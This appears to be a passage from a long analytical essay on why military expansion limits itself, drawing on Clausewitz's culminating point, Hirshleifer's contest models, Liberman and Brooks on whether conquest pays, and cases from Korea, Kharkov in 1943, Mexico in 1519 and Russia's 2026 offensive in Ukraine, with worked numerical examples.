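When the two sides have resources of 60 and 40, the poorer side spends 63 per cent of its resources on fighting and the richer side 42 per cent, and they end up equal. When they have 80 and 20, the richer side's four-to-one advantage shrinks to about 1.2 to one if decisiveness is low and grows to about 5.5 to one if it is high. In *The Paradox of Power*, a later chapter in a handbook of experimental economics, Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith also state that the richer side gains ground only when conflict is decisive enough.

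Wars of conquest may often be that decisive, because an invader that destroys the enemy's army and takes its capital may end the contest, whereas in the model neither side can eliminate the other. The model also excludes surrender, though many weak states do surrender. In the last two rows, the poorer side produces nothing and lives on its share of its rival's output, which no real country could do for long.

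The Korean War shows both possibilities. North Korea committed nearly everything it had and still collapsed in September 1950. China was far poorer than the United States but sent its best field army, and by the spring of 1951 it had nearly 950,000 men in Korea, while Washington was anxious to keep troops for Europe. Hirshleifer predicted this pattern, though China also had a stronger motive than his model includes, because the fighting was on its border.

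### When opposition outgrows the expander

Opponents can catch up with an expander only if they notice in time what it is doing. The American advance in Korea was obvious to Beijing, and MacArthur accompanied it with public demands for surrender. An expander, in turn, has no reason to adjust to growing opposition it cannot see. China's preparations were partly visible, but its troops crossed the Yalu undetected, so the UN command did not close the gap between its two forces or fall back to a better line.

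Neighbours who notice an expansion still need time to act, so fast conquest can forestall resistance if they are not ready. American troops crossed the 38th parallel on 9 October 1950 and reached Pyongyang only ten days later. China could respond in time because it had been moving troops to the border since July, and four of its armies crossed the Yalu between about 14 and 20 October. If it had started preparing on 9 October, it would probably have found the UN army already on the river.

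China also had the advantage that it could act almost alone. Most opponents of an expanding state have to combine, and each would rather let the others do the fighting. Suppose it takes 100 units of strength to stop a conqueror, and five neighbours have 30 each. Any four are enough, so each can hope to be the one that stays out. If two stay out, the other three have only 90 and lose. Qin's rivals had this problem for generations, and Qin spent money to make it worse.

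The neighbours' willingness to run these risks depends on what they expect the expander to do next. They lose little by waiting if it will stop at the next river, but otherwise they will have to fight it later, when it is stronger and they have fewer allies. The expander can therefore weaken the opposition by convincing others that its aims are limited. Washington was late to understand this. On 9 November Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested a buffer zone along the Yalu, and on 24 November the Joint Chiefs proposed that MacArthur pull back from the river after reaching it. MacArthur refused, saying the Chinese would see a withdrawal as weakness. The Chinese attacked the Eighth Army the night after the proposal went out.

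## Why attackers go too far and why the reversal is severe

The American Eighth Army was still attacking when the Chinese struck it on 25 November 1950, and three days later it was in full retreat. This fits Clausewitz's claim that history shows an attacker is often in the greatest danger just as its offensive ends and it goes over to the defensive. That claim is hard to reconcile with his view that defence is the stronger form of war, because an army that can still advance should then be able to stop safely. His chapter on the culminating point leaves this difficulty open.

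### What a halted invader keeps

Clausewitz answers that some defences are much weaker than others. An invader who halts keeps only one of the four advantages of defence in full, the use of the ground, since a river or a ridge protects him as well as anyone else. He usually no longer has a prepared theatre of war, and the people are now against him. Waiting also helps him much less, because a country that has just lost territory is unlikely to hesitate to attack.

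The shape of the invader's position also makes it vulnerable. Clausewitz places it at the tip of a triangle that the offensive has pushed far into the country, where the enemy can attack from the sides as well as the front.

This removes the contradiction only for invaders who have lost those advantages. An army that halts among people who welcome it, or that has a winter to dig trenches and build depots, regains some of the advantages. Clausewitz allows for this when he says that the prepared theatre "generally" vanishes. His argument therefore applies best to fast, deep advances into hostile country and least to slow, short ones.

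### Advancing without being able to hold

The invented campaign against a steady defender, in which 300,000 men attack 200,000 and the two sides lose 30,000 and 10,000 for every 100 km, gives an idea of how much this matters. It assumed that a halted attacker needs the same strength as the defender. Suppose instead that it needs *r* times the defender's strength. It can then hold its ground up to a distance of

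1,000 × (3 − 2*r*)/(3 − *r*) km.

If the usual advantages of defence still apply, *r* might be 0.8, and the attacker can hold its ground as far as 636 km. For an improvised defence against an angry enemy, *r* might be 1.2, and the limit falls to 333 km. Suppose also that the attacker can keep advancing as long as it has at least as many men as the defender, which it does up to 500 km.

| Distance (km) | Attacker | Defender | Needed to hold if *r* = 0.8 | Needed to hold if *r* = 1.2 |
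|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 210,000 | 170,000 | 136,000 | 204,000 |
| 400 | 180,000 | 160,000 | 128,000 | 192,000 |
| 500 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 120,000 | 180,000 |
| 600 | 120,000 | 140,000 | 112,000 | 168,000 |

When *r* is 0.8, the attacker can hold any ground it reaches. At 500 km it can no longer push the enemy back, but it still has 30,000 more men than it needs to hold. When *r* is 1.2, an attacker between 333 and 500 km can push the enemy back but could not hold its ground if it stopped. At 400 km it has 20,000 more men than the defender but 12,000 fewer than it needs to hold.

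An army that wins the battles it starts can still lose when the enemy attacks. While it is advancing, it only has to be stronger where it attacks. It can strip its flanks for a few days to make up a striking force, and the enemy may be too busy reacting to exploit the gaps. Once it halts, the enemy chooses where to fight, so it has to be strong enough everywhere.

An attacking army is in most danger when it first halts, because its defences improve with time. Suppose it stops at 450 km, with 165,000 men against 155,000, and digging in lowers *r* from 1.2 by 0.01 a day. If neither side receives reinforcements, an enemy that attacks in the first week should win, but the army is safe after 14 days. This would explain Clausewitz's observation about the end of an offensive, though in practice the enemy also gets stronger while it waits.

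### Why the reversal is severe

Clausewitz gives two main causes for the violent reaction that follows when an attacker oversteps the culminating point. The conquered country is too disorganised to support a retreating army, and a serious defeat is much harder on troops who were expecting another victory. The enemy becomes bold, the invader's men lose heart, and their losses on the retreat rise. By then, according to Clausewitz, the invader is usually thankful to escape having lost all its conquests but none of its own territory.

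The attacker also cannot simply undo the last part of its march. In the example with *r* at 1.2, an army at 450 km has gone 117 km too far. It has 165,000 men and needs 186,000 to hold its ground. Suppose half of the 300 men it lost per kilometre were garrisons that it can collect on the way back. It then gains 150 men per kilometre and has to retreat 140 km to be safe. If only a quarter were garrisons, it has to retreat 280 km, and if none were, retreating cannot make it safe. This assumes that the enemy gains no strength and the army loses no men during the retreat.

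Clausewitz cites experience but gives no figures for how often reversals are this bad. Napoleon's retreat from Moscow fits his description, but he also says that the victors who stopped at equilibrium in earlier wars did not always have to retreat. Severe reversals are therefore probably typical of armies that go well past the limit, rather than of every army that reaches it.

### Why commanders miss the point

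Clausewitz thinks even sensible generals can go too far. He compares an offensive to a moving body, which a small force can stop only if it acts for long enough. Similarly, a reason to halt that would persuade a commander at rest may not have time to sink in during a rapid advance. Confidence also drives attackers on, and like a horse pulling a load uphill, they may find it "less difficult to advance than to stop". They can therefore pass the culminating point without noticing.

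Slow reporting adds to the problem. Suppose the army in the example advances 15 km a day and its staff needs two weeks to collect reliable figures. At 400 km, the staff is working with figures from the 190 km mark, when the army had 243,000 men against 181,000, or 1.34 times the enemy's strength. Those figures suggest that the army could halt safely even if it needed 1.2 times the enemy's strength to do so, but the true ratio is now 1.13.

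Gains are also much easier to see than losses or new threats. When an army captures a city, its government can announce it the same day, and anyone can find the city on a map. The army's worn-out trucks and half-strength battalions appear only in reports that few people read. The enemy's new reserves may matter most, and the enemy tries hard to hide them.

Yet Clausewitz thought that most generals stop too early. Danger and responsibility weigh on them, so they "prefer to fall short of the mark", while bold and enterprising generals tend to go past it.

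This caution can be sensible if going too far does more harm than stopping early. Suppose a commander's best estimate of his limit is 500 km, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 100 km, and each kilometre too far does four times as much harm as each kilometre too few. To minimise the expected harm, he should stop at about 416 km, where there is a one in five chance that he has already passed the limit. He will still go too far in one campaign out of five, compared with half the time if he always marched to his best estimate. A single disaster is therefore weak evidence that a general judged badly.

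Clausewitz's claim about most generals is hard to check because historians can study the defeat of an army that went too far, but nobody finds out how much further a cautious army could have gone.

### Kharkov, February and March 1943

The Soviet advance into eastern Ukraine in early 1943 combined several of these errors. When the last German troops at Stalingrad surrendered on 2 February, two Soviet army groups were already attacking much further west. General Filipp Golikov's army group was to take Kharkov, and General Nikolai Vatutin's was to drive towards the Sea of Azov and cut off the German armies in the Donbas. The early results looked impressive. Kursk fell on 8 February, and a week later the SS corps defending Kharkov abandoned the city against Hitler's orders.

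The strain on the Soviet forces was less obvious. Besides the worn-down divisions and the lack of reserves that Vego criticises, the spearheads were running short of fuel. One tank corps ran out and stopped on the approaches to Zaporizhzhia, where the German commander, Field Marshal Erich von Manstein, had his headquarters.

Manstein was gathering his armoured divisions to attack the Soviet flanks when Soviet reconnaissance saw German tanks on the move. Vatutin and his superiors concluded that the Germans were escaping across the Dnieper. A column on the road can look much the same in either case, and after Stalingrad a German collapse seemed plausible. The condition of the German units would have been better evidence, because a disintegrating army, unlike one retreating in good order, leaves large numbers of prisoners and guns behind.

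Manstein struck around 20 February, and for several days Vatutin kept ordering his troops forward. By early March the Germans had driven them back to the Donets river. The Germans then turned north and retook Kharkov in mid-March and Belgorod on the 18th, before the spring thaw and fresh Soviet armies stopped them.

The reversal was fast and brought heavy losses, but the Soviet armies fell back only roughly 100 to 200 km after advancing as much as 700, and they kept Kursk. This does not fit Clausewitz's claim that the reaction is commonly much greater than the blow. One likely reason is that the Soviet armies were recapturing their own country. They had not lost the people's support as a foreign invader would, and the Soviet command still had reserves to send.

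### Ukraine: the initiative and the front line

Vatutin had only days to decide whether his enemy was collapsing, while analysts of the current war in Ukraine have had more than a year, with new maps every day, to judge whether Russia's offensive has run out of strength. Much of their argument is about the initiative, the ability to decide where and when to fight while the other side has to react.

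The Institute for the Study of War has become steadily more doubtful about Russia's offensive. In the institute's daily report *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 12, 2026*, Saunders (2026) states that Ukraine had successfully contested the initiative since late 2025, had held Russia to almost no net gains since March, and had counterattacked successfully around Kupiansk, Oleksandrivka and Lyman. In Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026), the institute judged that Russia had lost the initiative in much of the theatre but retained it near Dobropillia, a small town in the west of the Donetsk region.

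Russia's gains around Dobropillia may not be worth the effort it has put into them. Its larger objective in the region is the "Fortress Belt", a chain of heavily defended cities that includes Kramatorsk. According to *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war* (Cole, 2026), capturing Dobropillia would not enable the sweeping advances Russia would need to encircle the belt.

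The institute's assessment of 1 December covers all of November. According to Saillofest's summary in *Les pertes de l'armée russe ont doublé en un an* (2026), Russia took or consolidated 40 per cent more ground than in October, but Ukraine recaptured nearly as much. Smart and Pfarrer add in *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (2026) that, in the institute's view, Russia achieved none of its major battlefield objectives that month.

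| | October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground Russia took or consolidated (sq km) | 140 | 196 |
| Net change in Russian-held ground (sq km) | −27 | just under +20 |
| Russian casualties, by Ukraine's count | 54,400 | 68,104 |

### Why the area counts differ

By another estimate, Russian-held territory shrank by 88 square kilometres in November and by 257 over three months. Костенко (2026), in *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*, reports these figures from Black Bird Group, an organisation that tracks the war.

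The main difficulty is deciding what counts as Russian-held. Russia now attacks largely by infiltration, in which small groups of soldiers slip between Ukrainian positions without controlling the ground around them. The institute keeps these areas separate from those it thinks Russia controls, and including them can change the totals considerably. In October, according to Critical Threats, Russia's net loss was 27 square kilometres without the infiltrated areas and 76 with them.

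Estimates of territorial change also depend on when mapmakers count infiltrated ground as captured. Saillofest reports that 36 per cent of the ground Russia captured in November, about 71 square kilometres, lay in areas it had infiltrated in earlier months. A mapmaker who had marked those areas as Russian in the summer would not count them again in November, which alone could turn a net gain of 20 square kilometres into a loss of about 50. This difference in timing may explain part of the gap between the institute and Black Bird Group, though the two groups also have to judge different evidence.

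Summaries of the same data can disagree. Saillofest reports a net Russian loss of about 300 square kilometres from March to November. ta3's *Moskva hlási len minimálne územné zisky* (2026) cites an AFP analysis of the institute's data that found an average gain of about 10.5 square kilometres a month since May, or about 74 in all. If both were right, Russia would have lost about 370 square kilometres in March and April alone. Such a loss is hard to reconcile with the institute's description of almost no net change since March, so the two calculations probably treat infiltrated areas differently.

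According to AFP, Russia was taking hundreds of square kilometres a month in 2024 and 2025. Sources disagree on whether it gained 20 square kilometres in November or lost 88, but either way its advance had nearly stopped. The difference matters only if an analyst's test depends on whether the monthly figure is above or below zero.

### Casualties and replacements

The casualty figures come from the Ukrainian General Staff, which has an obvious interest in high numbers. *Russia lost 68,000 soldiers in November to gain 20sq km of Ukraine* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report, describes the 68,104 soldiers as killed or seriously wounded and notes that Al Jazeera could not verify either side's claims. *Ukraine Estimates Record 68,104 Russian Personnel Losses in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) is more cautious, explaining that Ukraine's bulletins do not separate the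 dead from the wounded and that the total may include others who have left combat.

If Ukraine's count of Russian casualties in November is roughly right, Russia is not replacing its losses. Smart and Pfarrer cite an estimate by the economist Janis Kluge that about 263,000 people signed Russian military contracts in the first nine months of 2026, or 29,000 a month. At that rate, the army would shrink unless more than half of November's casualties returned to duty. If the true casualty figure were half as large, however, the monthly shortfall would be only about 5,000 men, before counting any wounded who recovered.

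Clausewitz's theory suggests that an attacker will suffer more casualties per square kilometre gained as an offensive runs down. By these figures the rate fell slightly, from about 390 Russian casualties for each square kilometre taken or consolidated in October to about 350 in November. Leaving out the ground that Russian troops had already infiltrated raises the November figure to more than 540, but a fair comparison would need the same correction for October.

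### One analyst's test

Torres, in Jomini of the West, lists four conditions that would make him think it less likely that the Donbas offensive has culminated. Three concern the ground around Dobropillia, where his measurements show that the line had moved little. On both 23 and 30 November, Russian-held ground covered 0.2 km of the road from Dobropillia to Kramatorsk and came within 1.7 km of Dobropillia's centre. Russian attacks across the whole front fell from 179 a day to 147.

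The condition about net territory in the Donbas is less useful than the others. Torres's "Donbas" is a military sector that runs from Kupiansk, in the Kharkiv region, to Mezhova, in the Dnipropetrovsk region, and he measures territory there using a front line based on Ukrainian military data. His figures show Russia losing ground in the sector. AFP's analysis of the institute's data shows Russia gaining about 80 square kilometres in the Donetsk region in November and nearly 60 in the Kharkiv region, though losses elsewhere offset these gains. The areas do not match exactly, but Torres might have had to lower his estimate if he had used the institute's map.

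Russia's losses in his sector also came from around Kupiansk and Lyman, some distance from its main effort. They are weak evidence of whether its troops at Dobropillia can still advance, which is the test in the American definition of culmination. They are better evidence of culmination in Clausewitz's sense, because an army that can attack in one place only by exposing itself in another has trouble holding what it has taken. Meduza's *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle* (2026) reports that Russian commanders took this risk when they strengthened the push in the Donbas by weakening their line where the Donetsk, Dnipropetrovsk and Zaporizhzhia regions meet.

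Torres now thinks it likely, rather than very likely, that Ukraine holds the initiative, and only on two stretches of the front. He also thinks Ukraine's ground operations have probably paused, after gaining 61 square kilometres in the previous three weeks. If so, Ukrainian exhaustion may explain November's quiet end as much as Russian exhaustion does.

### Culmination or a pause

The front line hardly moves whether an offensive has culminated or paused to refit, but the attacker's behaviour behind the front should differ. A resting army sends tired units to the rear, brings them back up to strength and builds up stocks, and its casualties fall. A quiet month with low losses, followed by heavier attacks from refreshed units, would therefore be a good sign of a pause.

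In November, the institute counted an average of 17 Russian attacks a day around Dobropillia, down from 30 in October, Dominican Republic Post reports. Yet by Ukraine's count, Russia's total casualties rose by a quarter. An army that attacks less often at its main objective while losing more men is probably wearing out rather than resting. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the casualty figures cover the whole front and long-range drones can kill men who are not attacking.

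Some evidence also points to a pause. Meduza judges that both armies are ready to commit more reserves to the battle, which a fully spent attacker could not do, and the freezing ground favours a new attack. If Russia attacks Dobropillia with fresh units this winter and cuts the road to Kramatorsk, Torres will have been wrong. If Russia keeps sending in the same depleted units and the line does not move, he was probably right.

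Russian leaders also have political reasons to continue an attack that is no longer working. Meduza writes that a new round of American-brokered talks has intensified the fighting, because each side wants to convince Washington that it is winning. In October Vladimir Putin said publicly that Ukraine planned to hold the rest of the Donbas for a year and a half, and that Russia would take it much sooner. A government that has made such a promise will find it hard to stop attacking, even if its generals recognise that the attack has reached its culminating point.

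So far Russia has suffered nothing like the reversal Clausewitz describes. The largest Ukrainian counter-offensive Meduza mentions pushed one Russian army back 12 to 15 km over several months. One explanation, following Clausewitz's own reasoning, is that the Russians had advanced slowly and over short distances, so they had time to dig in and bring their depots forward. An army that halts in these conditions keeps much more of a defender's advantages than just the use of the ground. The sector the Russians weakened to reinforce the Donbas may be more vulnerable.

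## When conquest pays for itself

An attacker that advances slowly can dig in and keep what it has taken, but it is much better off if the captured land also supplies the next advance. In the invented campaign along a corridor 100 km wide, each 100 km supplied 5,000 recruits and took 15,000 men to hold, so the attacker's free force shrank as it advanced. If each 100 km had supplied 20,000 recruits, the attacker would have had 245,000 free men after 900 km, compared with 200,000 at the start. Conquests like this are the main reason to doubt that expansion always limits itself.

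### Cumulative resources

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera, in *Military Power and the Causes of War*, calls resources cumulative to the extent that controlling one lets a state control another. His examples are industry that a state can turn into military power, land that shields its home territory, and the credibility of its threats and promises. He argues that war becomes more likely as resources become more cumulative.

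A captured resource makes the next conquest easier only if it yields more than holding it uses up, as in the corridor example. In *Causes of War*, Van Evera thinks states today can rarely use one conquest to achieve another, though their leaders often believe they can.

### What Germany took from occupied Europe

Peter Liberman concluded in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that a ruthless invader can repress opposition and force an industrial society to collaborate. He studied the German occupations of the two world wars, the occupation of the Ruhr and Rhineland in the 1920s, the Japanese empire and the Soviet bloc. Many scholars had assumed that nationalism would lead the people of any modern country to strike, sabotage and rebel until the occupation cost more than it brought in. Development can even help the invader, because a rich country has more to take and people who do not grow their own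 food have to work for whoever controls the rations.

German-occupied Western Europe is the best evidence that conquest can pay for itself. Scherner and White report in *Paying for Hitler's War* that France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany. By 1943, half of the French workforce worked for the German war effort. Money from abroad covered about a quarter to a third of Germany's war costs.

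Germany got much of this without seizing it at gunpoint. When a French firm exported goods to Germany, the French side paid it in francs, and Germany left its debt to France unpaid. Creating those francs caused inflation, so French consumers paid for the exports through higher prices. France also had to pay occupation charges. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) estimates from an economic model that France's payments were equivalent to cutting its consumption by 16 per cent for twenty years. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*, these payments were probably the most a conqueror can extract while leaving a state intact.

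The cost of control to the Germans is harder to calculate. Scherner and White cite research showing that Germany spent a considerable share of the French payments on the war in the East, so the payments must have been well above the cost of the occupation itself. But German control had limits. Dutch farmers hid about 20 to 25 per cent of agricultural production from the authorities, and Denmark, where the occupation was politically different, delivered only about a tenth of its output.

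Liberman roughly estimates that a vassal is worth at least half as much economically as a committed ally, excluding the cost of winning the war and any costs that other states impose on the conqueror. Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, notes that Liberman accepts that conquest typically does not pay after these costs. By June 1944, Germany had nearly 60 divisions in France and the Low Countries, mainly to meet an Allied landing. The accounts of the occupation omit these divisions, but Germany could not use them against the Red Army.

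In *Vassals can be good for you*, a sceptical review of Liberman's book, Danchev asked whether conquest was paying in Bosnia, Chechnya or Gaza. These cases are poor tests of a claim about rich industrial societies. Brooks's objections are more serious because they concern the countries Liberman had in mind.

### Whether modern economies are worth less to a conqueror

Brooks first questions Liberman's choice of cases. Liberman could study only countries that an invader had held firmly enough to exploit. Countries whose people and armies resist hardest often escape conquest, so the sample probably contains too many that were easy to control. Germany's success in exploiting France in 1940 is weak evidence of how Britain would have behaved under occupation.

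The Soviet bloc, the only case from after 1945, is the weakest for Liberman's argument. The Soviet Union took a great deal from East Germany just after the war. But one estimate that Brooks cites put the cost of the whole Soviet empire as high as 3 per cent of Soviet national product in 1980, with 64 per cent of that going to Eastern Europe. A 1988 report put the subsidy to the East European allies at $17 billion a year. Liberman replies that these countries' own military spending was worth more to the Soviet Union than the subsidies. That depends on whether their armies would have fought for the Soviet Union, and Brooks reasonably doubts that the Czechoslovak and Hungarian armies would have after Soviet troops invaded their countries.

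His main argument concerns changes in production since the Second World War. Firms now spread their work over several countries and depend on foreign partners, so an invader that captures one country may get only some of the stages needed to make a product. Nike, for example, had its management and research in Oregon and all its production abroad, so an invader of Oregon would have captured none of its factories.

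Economies that depend on knowledge create further problems for a conqueror:

- Skilled people can leave, and they are often the ones with the best access to international travel.
- Machines are worth less when the conqueror ships them home without the workers who know how to run them.
- Investors are reluctant to fund risky ideas under a ruler who can confiscate the profits.
- Many firms have become more inventive by supervising people less, which is hard to combine with a police state.

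Brooks does not think any one of these points is decisive, and he limits his conclusion to the most advanced countries. His argument is deductive, since nobody has conquered a modern knowledge economy. His case that conquest would yield less is stronger than his case that it would yield a loss. Suppose a country produces 100 units, the conqueror extracts 40 per cent, and control costs 10, which leaves 30. If the loss of foreign partners and skilled workers halves production, the conqueror still gains 10, and would make a loss only if production fell below 25. The argument is also weak for oil fields, farmland or conscripts, which a conqueror can more easily exploit without relying on anyone's inventiveness.

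### The conquest of Mexico

A conqueror can avoid much of the burden of holding territory if local allies fight for it and govern the land it wins. Hernán Cortés landed on the coast of Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The Aztec empire collected tribute from subject towns that often resented it, and had never conquered its neighbour Tlaxcala. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés at first and then joined him. In November he entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, and soon took its ruler, Moctezuma, hostage.

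The Aztec capital rose against the Spaniards in 1520, and they lost hundreds of men as they fled on the night of 30 June. In Clausewitz's terms, Cortés had passed his culminating point by taking more than he could hold, but the Tlaxcalans took him in when they could have destroyed him. He returned with reinforcements and besieged the capital with around 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies from May 1521 until it fell in August. Even if there were only 50,000 allies, Spaniards made up less than 2 per cent of his army.

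Each town that changed sides took tribute, food and soldiers away from the Aztecs and gave some of them to Cortés. It usually kept its own rulers, so he did not have to spare Spaniards to garrison it. His strength could therefore grow as he advanced, whereas Napoleon's shrank as he advanced into Russia. Clausewitz allows for this when he lists new allies among an attacker's gains, but in Mexico they mattered far more than anything else on his list.

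Besides the alliances, smallpox helped the Spanish. It reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including Moctezuma's successor, though it also struck the Spaniards' allies. Spanish steel, horses and ships on the lake helped too. A conqueror can copy this use of alliances only where an empire already has many enemies among its neighbours and subjects.

### When the stronger side should fight

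A contest function is a formula that turns the resources two rivals commit into each one's chance of winning. In a common version, a side with resources *a* beats a side with resources *b* with probability

*a*^*g* / (*a*^*g* + *b*^*g*).

The exponent *g* is what Hirshleifer calls decisiveness. Suppose the winner takes everything both sides own and the loser is left with nothing. If one side starts with 2 units and the other with 1, their average holdings after a war are:

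| *g* | Richer side's chance of winning | Richer side's expected holding | Poorer side's expected holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 1.76 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 67% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 80% | 2.40 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 94% | 2.82 | 0.18 |

The richer side stakes *a* to win *b*, so it gains on average only if its odds of winning are better than *a* to *b*. Its odds are (*a*/*b*)^*g*, which exceeds *a*/*b* only when *g* is greater than 1. Being stronger is therefore not a sufficient reason to attack, since the stronger side also has more to lose. Even when the richer side gains on average, it risks ruin. At *g* = 2 it still loses everything in one war out of five, and a cautious ruler might want better odds.

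A holding cost raises the threshold. Suppose the cost of holding a conquest uses up a share *h* of what the conqueror captures. The richer side now stakes *a* to win only (1 − *h*)*b*, so it gains from fighting only if

*g* > 1 + ln(1/(1 − *h*)) / ln(*a*/*b*).

| Share lost to holding costs | Threshold at 10 against 9 | Threshold at 2 against 1 | Threshold at 4 against 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
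| 25% | 3.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 7.6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 14.2 | 3 | 2 |

If a vassal is worth half its own resources, which is close to Liberman's estimate, a side with a two-to-one advantage needs *g* above 2 for the war to pay. A side with 10 units against 9 needs *g* above 7.6, and at that value its slight lead gives it a 69 per cent chance of winning. If holding costs use up everything the conqueror captures, the war never pays.

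The threshold determines whether one war is worth fighting, but whether expansion sustains itself depends on how each victory affects the next war. Suppose an attacker with 2 units meets five rivals in turn, each with 1 unit, and *g* is 2.

| Net gain from each conquest | Strength before the fifth war | Chance of winning the fifth war | Chance of winning all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 6 | 97% | 63% |
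| +0.5 | 4 | 94% | 54% |
| 0 | 2 | 80% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 1 | 50% | 13% |

An attacker becomes safer as it goes if each conquest yields a net gain. But if each conquest takes more resources to hold than it yields, the attacker has lost its whole advantage by the fifth war despite having won every war so far, which is the pattern Clausewitz described. Even an attacker that keeps everything it captures has more than a one in three chance of losing at some point. The great serial conquerors were therefore probably lucky as well as strong, and some rulers who began just as well are obscure because they lost their second or third war.

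### Conquest among many kingdoms

*The Strategy of Conquest* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch, 2017) extends this contest to any number of kingdoms on a map. Each kingdom has resources and borders some of the others. A ruler chosen at random can stay at peace or attack neighbours one after another with everything he has. The winner of each war takes the loser's land and resources, and can then attack the loser's neighbours. The game ends when no ruler wants to fight.

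If *g* is greater than 1 and a chain of borders connects all the kingdoms, the game always ends with a single ruler. While at least three rulers remain, every one of them attacks when he gets the chance. This is because it pays to fight rivals separately, before one of them absorbs another. Take a ruler with 2 units who faces two rivals with 1 unit each:

| *g* | Chance of beating both rivals in turn | Chance of beating a kingdom that combines them |
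|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 72% | 50% |

Even weak rulers attack for this reason. Suppose three rulers have 3, 2 and 1 units, all three border one another, and *g* is 2. If the weakest attacks the middle one and then the strongest, he has a 10 per cent chance of winning both wars. If he waits until the other two have fought and then faces the winner, his chance of winning is about 4 per cent. He expects to lose by attacking, but would expect to lose more if he let a rival grow.

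Peace is possible if *g* is less than 1. The poorer side then gains from a war, but each ruler would rather let his rivals fight first and attack the larger kingdom that results. Several kingdoms can coexist if every ruler fears that one attack would start a war that lasts until only one kingdom is left. Dziubiński and colleagues calculated the outcome for thousands of random maps and found that peace was more likely when the kingdoms had similar resources. If one kingdom is much richer than the rest, the others have too much to gain from attacking it to stay at peace.

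They also add destruction to the model, so that each war destroys a fixed share of the two sides' combined resources. This can protect a small state that lies between two large ones. In their example, the large states have 10 and 9 units, *g* is 16, and each war destroys 20 per cent. Suppose the small state has 1 unit. If the larger neighbour conquers the small state, it is left with 80 per cent of 11 units, or 8.8, which makes it weaker than its main rival. Both large states therefore leave the small one alone. If they shared a border, the larger would attack the other at once, because it could expect to end up with about 12.8 units. The small state loses this protection once it has more than about 1.8 units, since conquering it then leaves the larger neighbour strong enough to attack its rival.

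In a different version of the paper, rulers can capture territory piece by piece. Dziubiński and colleagues find that one ruler ends up with everything whether *g* is above or below 1, because a ruler who has gained some land is harder to eliminate. Growth is slow and uncertain at first and then speeds up. They see this pattern in the rise of Rome, the Persian empire of Cyrus, Alexander's conquests, the Mauryan empire in India and the first Arab empire. They also discuss in detail Qin's unification of China, where Qin's rapid conquest of its rivals fits the pattern well.

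But these examples are weak evidence, because they are all empires that succeeded. The model also leaves out most of what Clausewitz thought would stop an attacker. In it, a ruler fights with his full strength at any distance, needs no garrisons, and never faces a revolt. Alexander's empire broke up soon after his death in 323 BC, but in the model no conquered kingdom regains its independence. Alliances can restrain a conqueror in one extension of the model. If any rulers may join forces and *g* is high, a ruler can conquer the rest only if he holds more than half of all resources.

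The value of *g* is also uncertain. Dziubiński and colleagues found no clear empirical evidence on it. They cite Clausewitz's observation that an army twice as large as its opponent almost never lost a battle, which would suggest a value of about 4. But *g* could be much lower for whole wars, which last long enough for attrition, distance and fresh recruits to change the relative size of the armies, as they did in Russia in 1812.

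### Gilpin's limit

In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), the political scientist Robert Gilpin argued that a state tries to expand until the marginal cost of further expansion equals or exceeds the marginal benefit. Early conquests may be cheap and profitable, but later ones tend to be further away, poorer or better defended.

In the invented example below, the first province yields 11 units a year and costs 3 to hold. Each further province yields 1 unit less than the one before and costs 1 unit more.

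| Provinces held | Yield of the last province | Cost of holding it | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 18 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 20 |
| 7 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| 9 | 3 | 11 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 12 | −10 |

Gilpin's state stops at five provinces. The empire as a whole brings in more than it costs until the ninth, so a government that looks only at the total may expand almost twice as far as it should. Clausewitz's general has a reason to go on past the point of greatest advantage, because he hopes to force a peace that will end his expenses, but a state that has to pay for its provinces every year does not.

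Gilpin also thought that the cost of keeping a dominant position tends to rise faster than a state's ability to pay for it. Rivals copy the state's weapons and methods, its allies leave it to pay for defence, and its own people want to consume more. If these pressures raise the yearly cost of each province by 2 units, the surplus of the state with five provinces falls from 20 to 10. The fifth province now costs 9 and yields 7, so the state has become overextended without moving its frontier.

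The account explains more clearly than Clausewitz's why a state would stop expanding, but it is just as hard to test. Governments also expand for security and prestige, which have no obvious price. If researchers can choose the value of prestige after the event, they can claim that any frontier was the point where costs equaled benefits.

### Kennedy and imperial overstretch

In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), the historian Paul Kennedy popularized the related argument that military power depends in the long run on economic strength relative to other states. A leading power acquires commitments while its economy is strong and keeps them after others have caught up. It then has to spend more on its armed forces, leaving less to invest in the economy that supports them. Kennedy called the result "imperial overstretch" and thought the United States was at risk of it because it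 could no longer defend all its interests and obligations at once.

Events soon seemed to contradict him. The Soviet Union collapsed first, and American defence spending fell from about 6 per cent of national income in the mid-1980s to about 3 per cent by the late 1990s while the economy grew strongly. In 2002 Kennedy himself wrote that no earlier power had been so far ahead of the others, and marvelled at how little this lead cost.

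Kennedy had also written about Soviet weakness, and he never said that American decline was inevitable. The better objections concern what causes decline. Joseph Nye argued in *Bound to Lead* (1990) that much of America's apparent decline was simply other countries' recovery from the Second World War. The political scientist Samuel Huntington thought that high consumption and low saving threatened the American economy more than its armed forces did. America's defence burden had been much heavier in the 1950s, when its economy did well. High military spending and slow growth may both occur in a declining state without one causing the other.

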